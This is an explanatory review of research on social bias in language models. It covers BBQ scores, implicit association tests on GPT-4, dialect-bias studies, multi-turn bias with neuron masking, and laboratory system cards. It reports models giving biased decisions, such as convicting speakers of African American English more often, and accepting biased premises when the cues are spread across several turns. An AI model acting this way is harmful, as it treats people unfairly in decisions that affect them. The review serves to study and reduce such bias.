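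The method also changes only the name. Real users from different groups may differ in how they write and what they write about, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect bias triggered by those differences.

### Fair answers and biased associations

By 2024, two research teams had found that models could answer direct questions about social groups fairly and still show strong bias in less direct tests. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 three standard tests, and it did well on all of them. One was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test. Its ambiguous questions describe two people but leave out, for example, which of them committed a theft, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. GPT-4 chose this answer 98% of the time. In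 the other two tests, its free text had similar sentiment across groups, and it treated groups nearly alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

The researchers then adapted a psychological test of association. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two names beside each. With Julia and Ben, and words about home and the office, the score is

bias = N(Julia, home) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, office) / N(Ben) − 1

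where N(Julia, home) is the number of home words that the model gives to Julia, and N(Julia) is the number of words it gives her in total. If each gets eight words, six of which fit the stereotype, the score is 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight positive words and "black" beside all eight negative ones, for a score of 1. The bias was weaker with African names than with colour words, but didn't disappear. Across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared on average.

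Bai and colleagues also tested decisions that compared two people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. This result need not conflict with the approvals that favoured African Americans, which concerned one applicant at a time and came from other models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A model could favour Black applicants when it assesses them individually and still assign them the less prestigious of two jobs.

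Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models for racial bias using prompts that didn't mention race. They put tweets in African American English (AAE) and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, into prompts such as "a person who says ___ tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the most strongly associated adjectives were all negative when the prompt only contained AAE, but all positive when it named African Americans.

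The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of standard English users. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its likely size in practice. The models chose both the adjectives and the verdicts from given options, so the study's evidence of hidden bias comes from understanding tasks rather than free text.

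### Dialect tests on newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers measured the gap between ratings within each pair using Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

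All three models still rated standard English more favourably. When they rated tweets one at a time, d for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69. When they rated both tweets in a pair together, the gaps generally grew, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. One likely reason is that the two tweets mean the same thing, so dialect is almost the only difference between them. An employer who asks a model to rank two applicants could therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score each one separately.

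Kondapally and colleagues also found that two of the models became more biased in these comparisons when the prompt named the dialect. They present this as contradicting the earlier finding that overt bias is milder. However, the earlier prompts named African Americans, not a dialect, and a model may have learned to avoid showing bias when a prompt names the group but not when it names the dialect.

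They then tried to debias Llama by training it to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap narrowed for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. So the debiasing did not carry over reliably between two rating tasks that used the same kind of tweets and the same traits. Neither task involved free text, so not every failure of transfer should be blamed on text generation.

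In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the dialect test to judgements about housing and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related both to race and to the prestige of a variety of English, and they warn that audits which inspect only generated text can miss this kind of bias. Lin and Li's (2025) survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, found that research on reducing implicit bias was still limited.

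### Bias that grows during a conversation

All these tests stop after one reply. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on FairMT-Bench, a set of 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Other models judged each reply, and the bias score was the share they rated as biased. Scores rose in later turns. Models that refused a biased question on its own could accept its premise when the user spread the cues over several messages.

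The conversations were meant to test this weakness, so the rise doesn't measure how often bias builds up in ordinary use. The score counts biased statements but doesn't compare how a model treats different groups.

To reduce the bias, the researchers looked for neurons that contributed most to the judges' scores, including those whose effect carried over from earlier turns. They then multiplied each selected neuron's output by a gate between 0 and 1:

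g = σ(αS + βC)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), S is the bias score for the turn, C measures how far bias persists from earlier turns, and the settings are α = 1 and β = 0.8. The aim is to suppress these neurons only when bias appears and let them work normally otherwise. As printed, though, the formula suppresses them less as bias increases, since the gate is 0.5 when S and C are both 0 and 0.86 when both are 1. The text describes stronger suppression for stronger bias, so the formula probably contains an error.

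The table gives the percentage of biased replies from Mistral-7B in the six kinds of conversation. "Removal" switches off the selected neurons permanently.

| Kind of conversation | No change | Removal | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| References back to earlier turns | 42.1 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| Scattered questions | 57.1 | 43.4 | 32.7 |
| Jailbreak tips | 22.5 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Misinformation | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 |
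| Negative feedback | 67.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 |
| Fixed format | 35.8 | 25.5 | 8.5 |

Masking reduced bias in five of the six, but increased it in the conversations based on jailbreak tips. It also damaged the coherence of replies less than permanent removal did. On a scale from 0 to 1, coherence was 0.90 with masking and 0.65 with permanent removal. In a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, masking lowered the score for gender from 33.0 to 26.4.

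Mistral-7B's average score on BBQ also fell, from 39.6 to 23.3, compared with 43.8 to 23.0 in the conversations. The same method appears to work about equally well on multiple-choice questions and free text. The free-text result deserves more caution because the judges that rated the replies also helped to select the neurons, which can exaggerate success. However, two people checked 20% of the samples, with substantial agreement between them.

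### What laboratories test

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. In two cards that Anthropic published in 2026, the bias section has three parts, on political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. BBQ, the part that directly concerns social groups, is a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 had almost perfect results on BBQ's ambiguous questions by early 2024, yet it still linked "black" with negative words. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence about a model's associations, and even weaker evidence about the stories it writes. The cards also include multi-turn conversations, but these are in the section on harmful requests.

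Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests written replies for political even-handedness, which it describes as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Political viewpoints aren't protected attributes in the sense used here, so these scores don't measure gender or racial bias. A similar method could compare the depth and quality of reference letters for women and men, which BBQ can't do.

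OpenAI said in 2024 that the test with users' names had become part of its standard evaluations and would inform decisions about releasing models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes a later test of GPT-5 that used 500 prompts about politics.

Anyone who combines tests of decisions and tests of writing into one score has to decide how much each counts. *HALF* (2025), which evaluates eight models on 12 datasets, weights severe, moderate and mild harms 3:2:1. It classes harms from news summaries and general-purpose chatbots as mild. A model's overall score could therefore improve if its high-stakes decisions became fairer, even if its everyday writing became more biased.

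### Tracing bias to a training step

An audit can show that a model people use treats two groups differently, which tests on GPT-2 can't, but it usually can't identify the cause. A chat model's preference for standard English, for example, could come from pretraining data that contains little African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The preference could also come from reward models that penalise the dialect. The finished model might behave the same way in either case, but more varied pretraining data would address only the first cause.

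Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of those linked to speakers of African American English (AAE) went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Outsiders can't be sure that human feedback was the only relevant difference between the two models.

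OpenAI compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning. Across four models and tasks, the bias linked to users' names was roughly 3 to 12 times as large before the training. A name is an indirect cue, like a dialect, so post-training can evidently reduce some bias in free text even when the prompt doesn't mention a group. The same training may nevertheless leave associations with dialect almost unchanged. The comparison doesn't show which examples or rewards reduced the bias.

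*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that little is known about how development choices affect fairness in use. It recommends that companies study this themselves or release enough information for others to study it. OLMo 3's developers released enough for Gadhia and colleagues to follow the bias in the model's stories from one training stage to the next.
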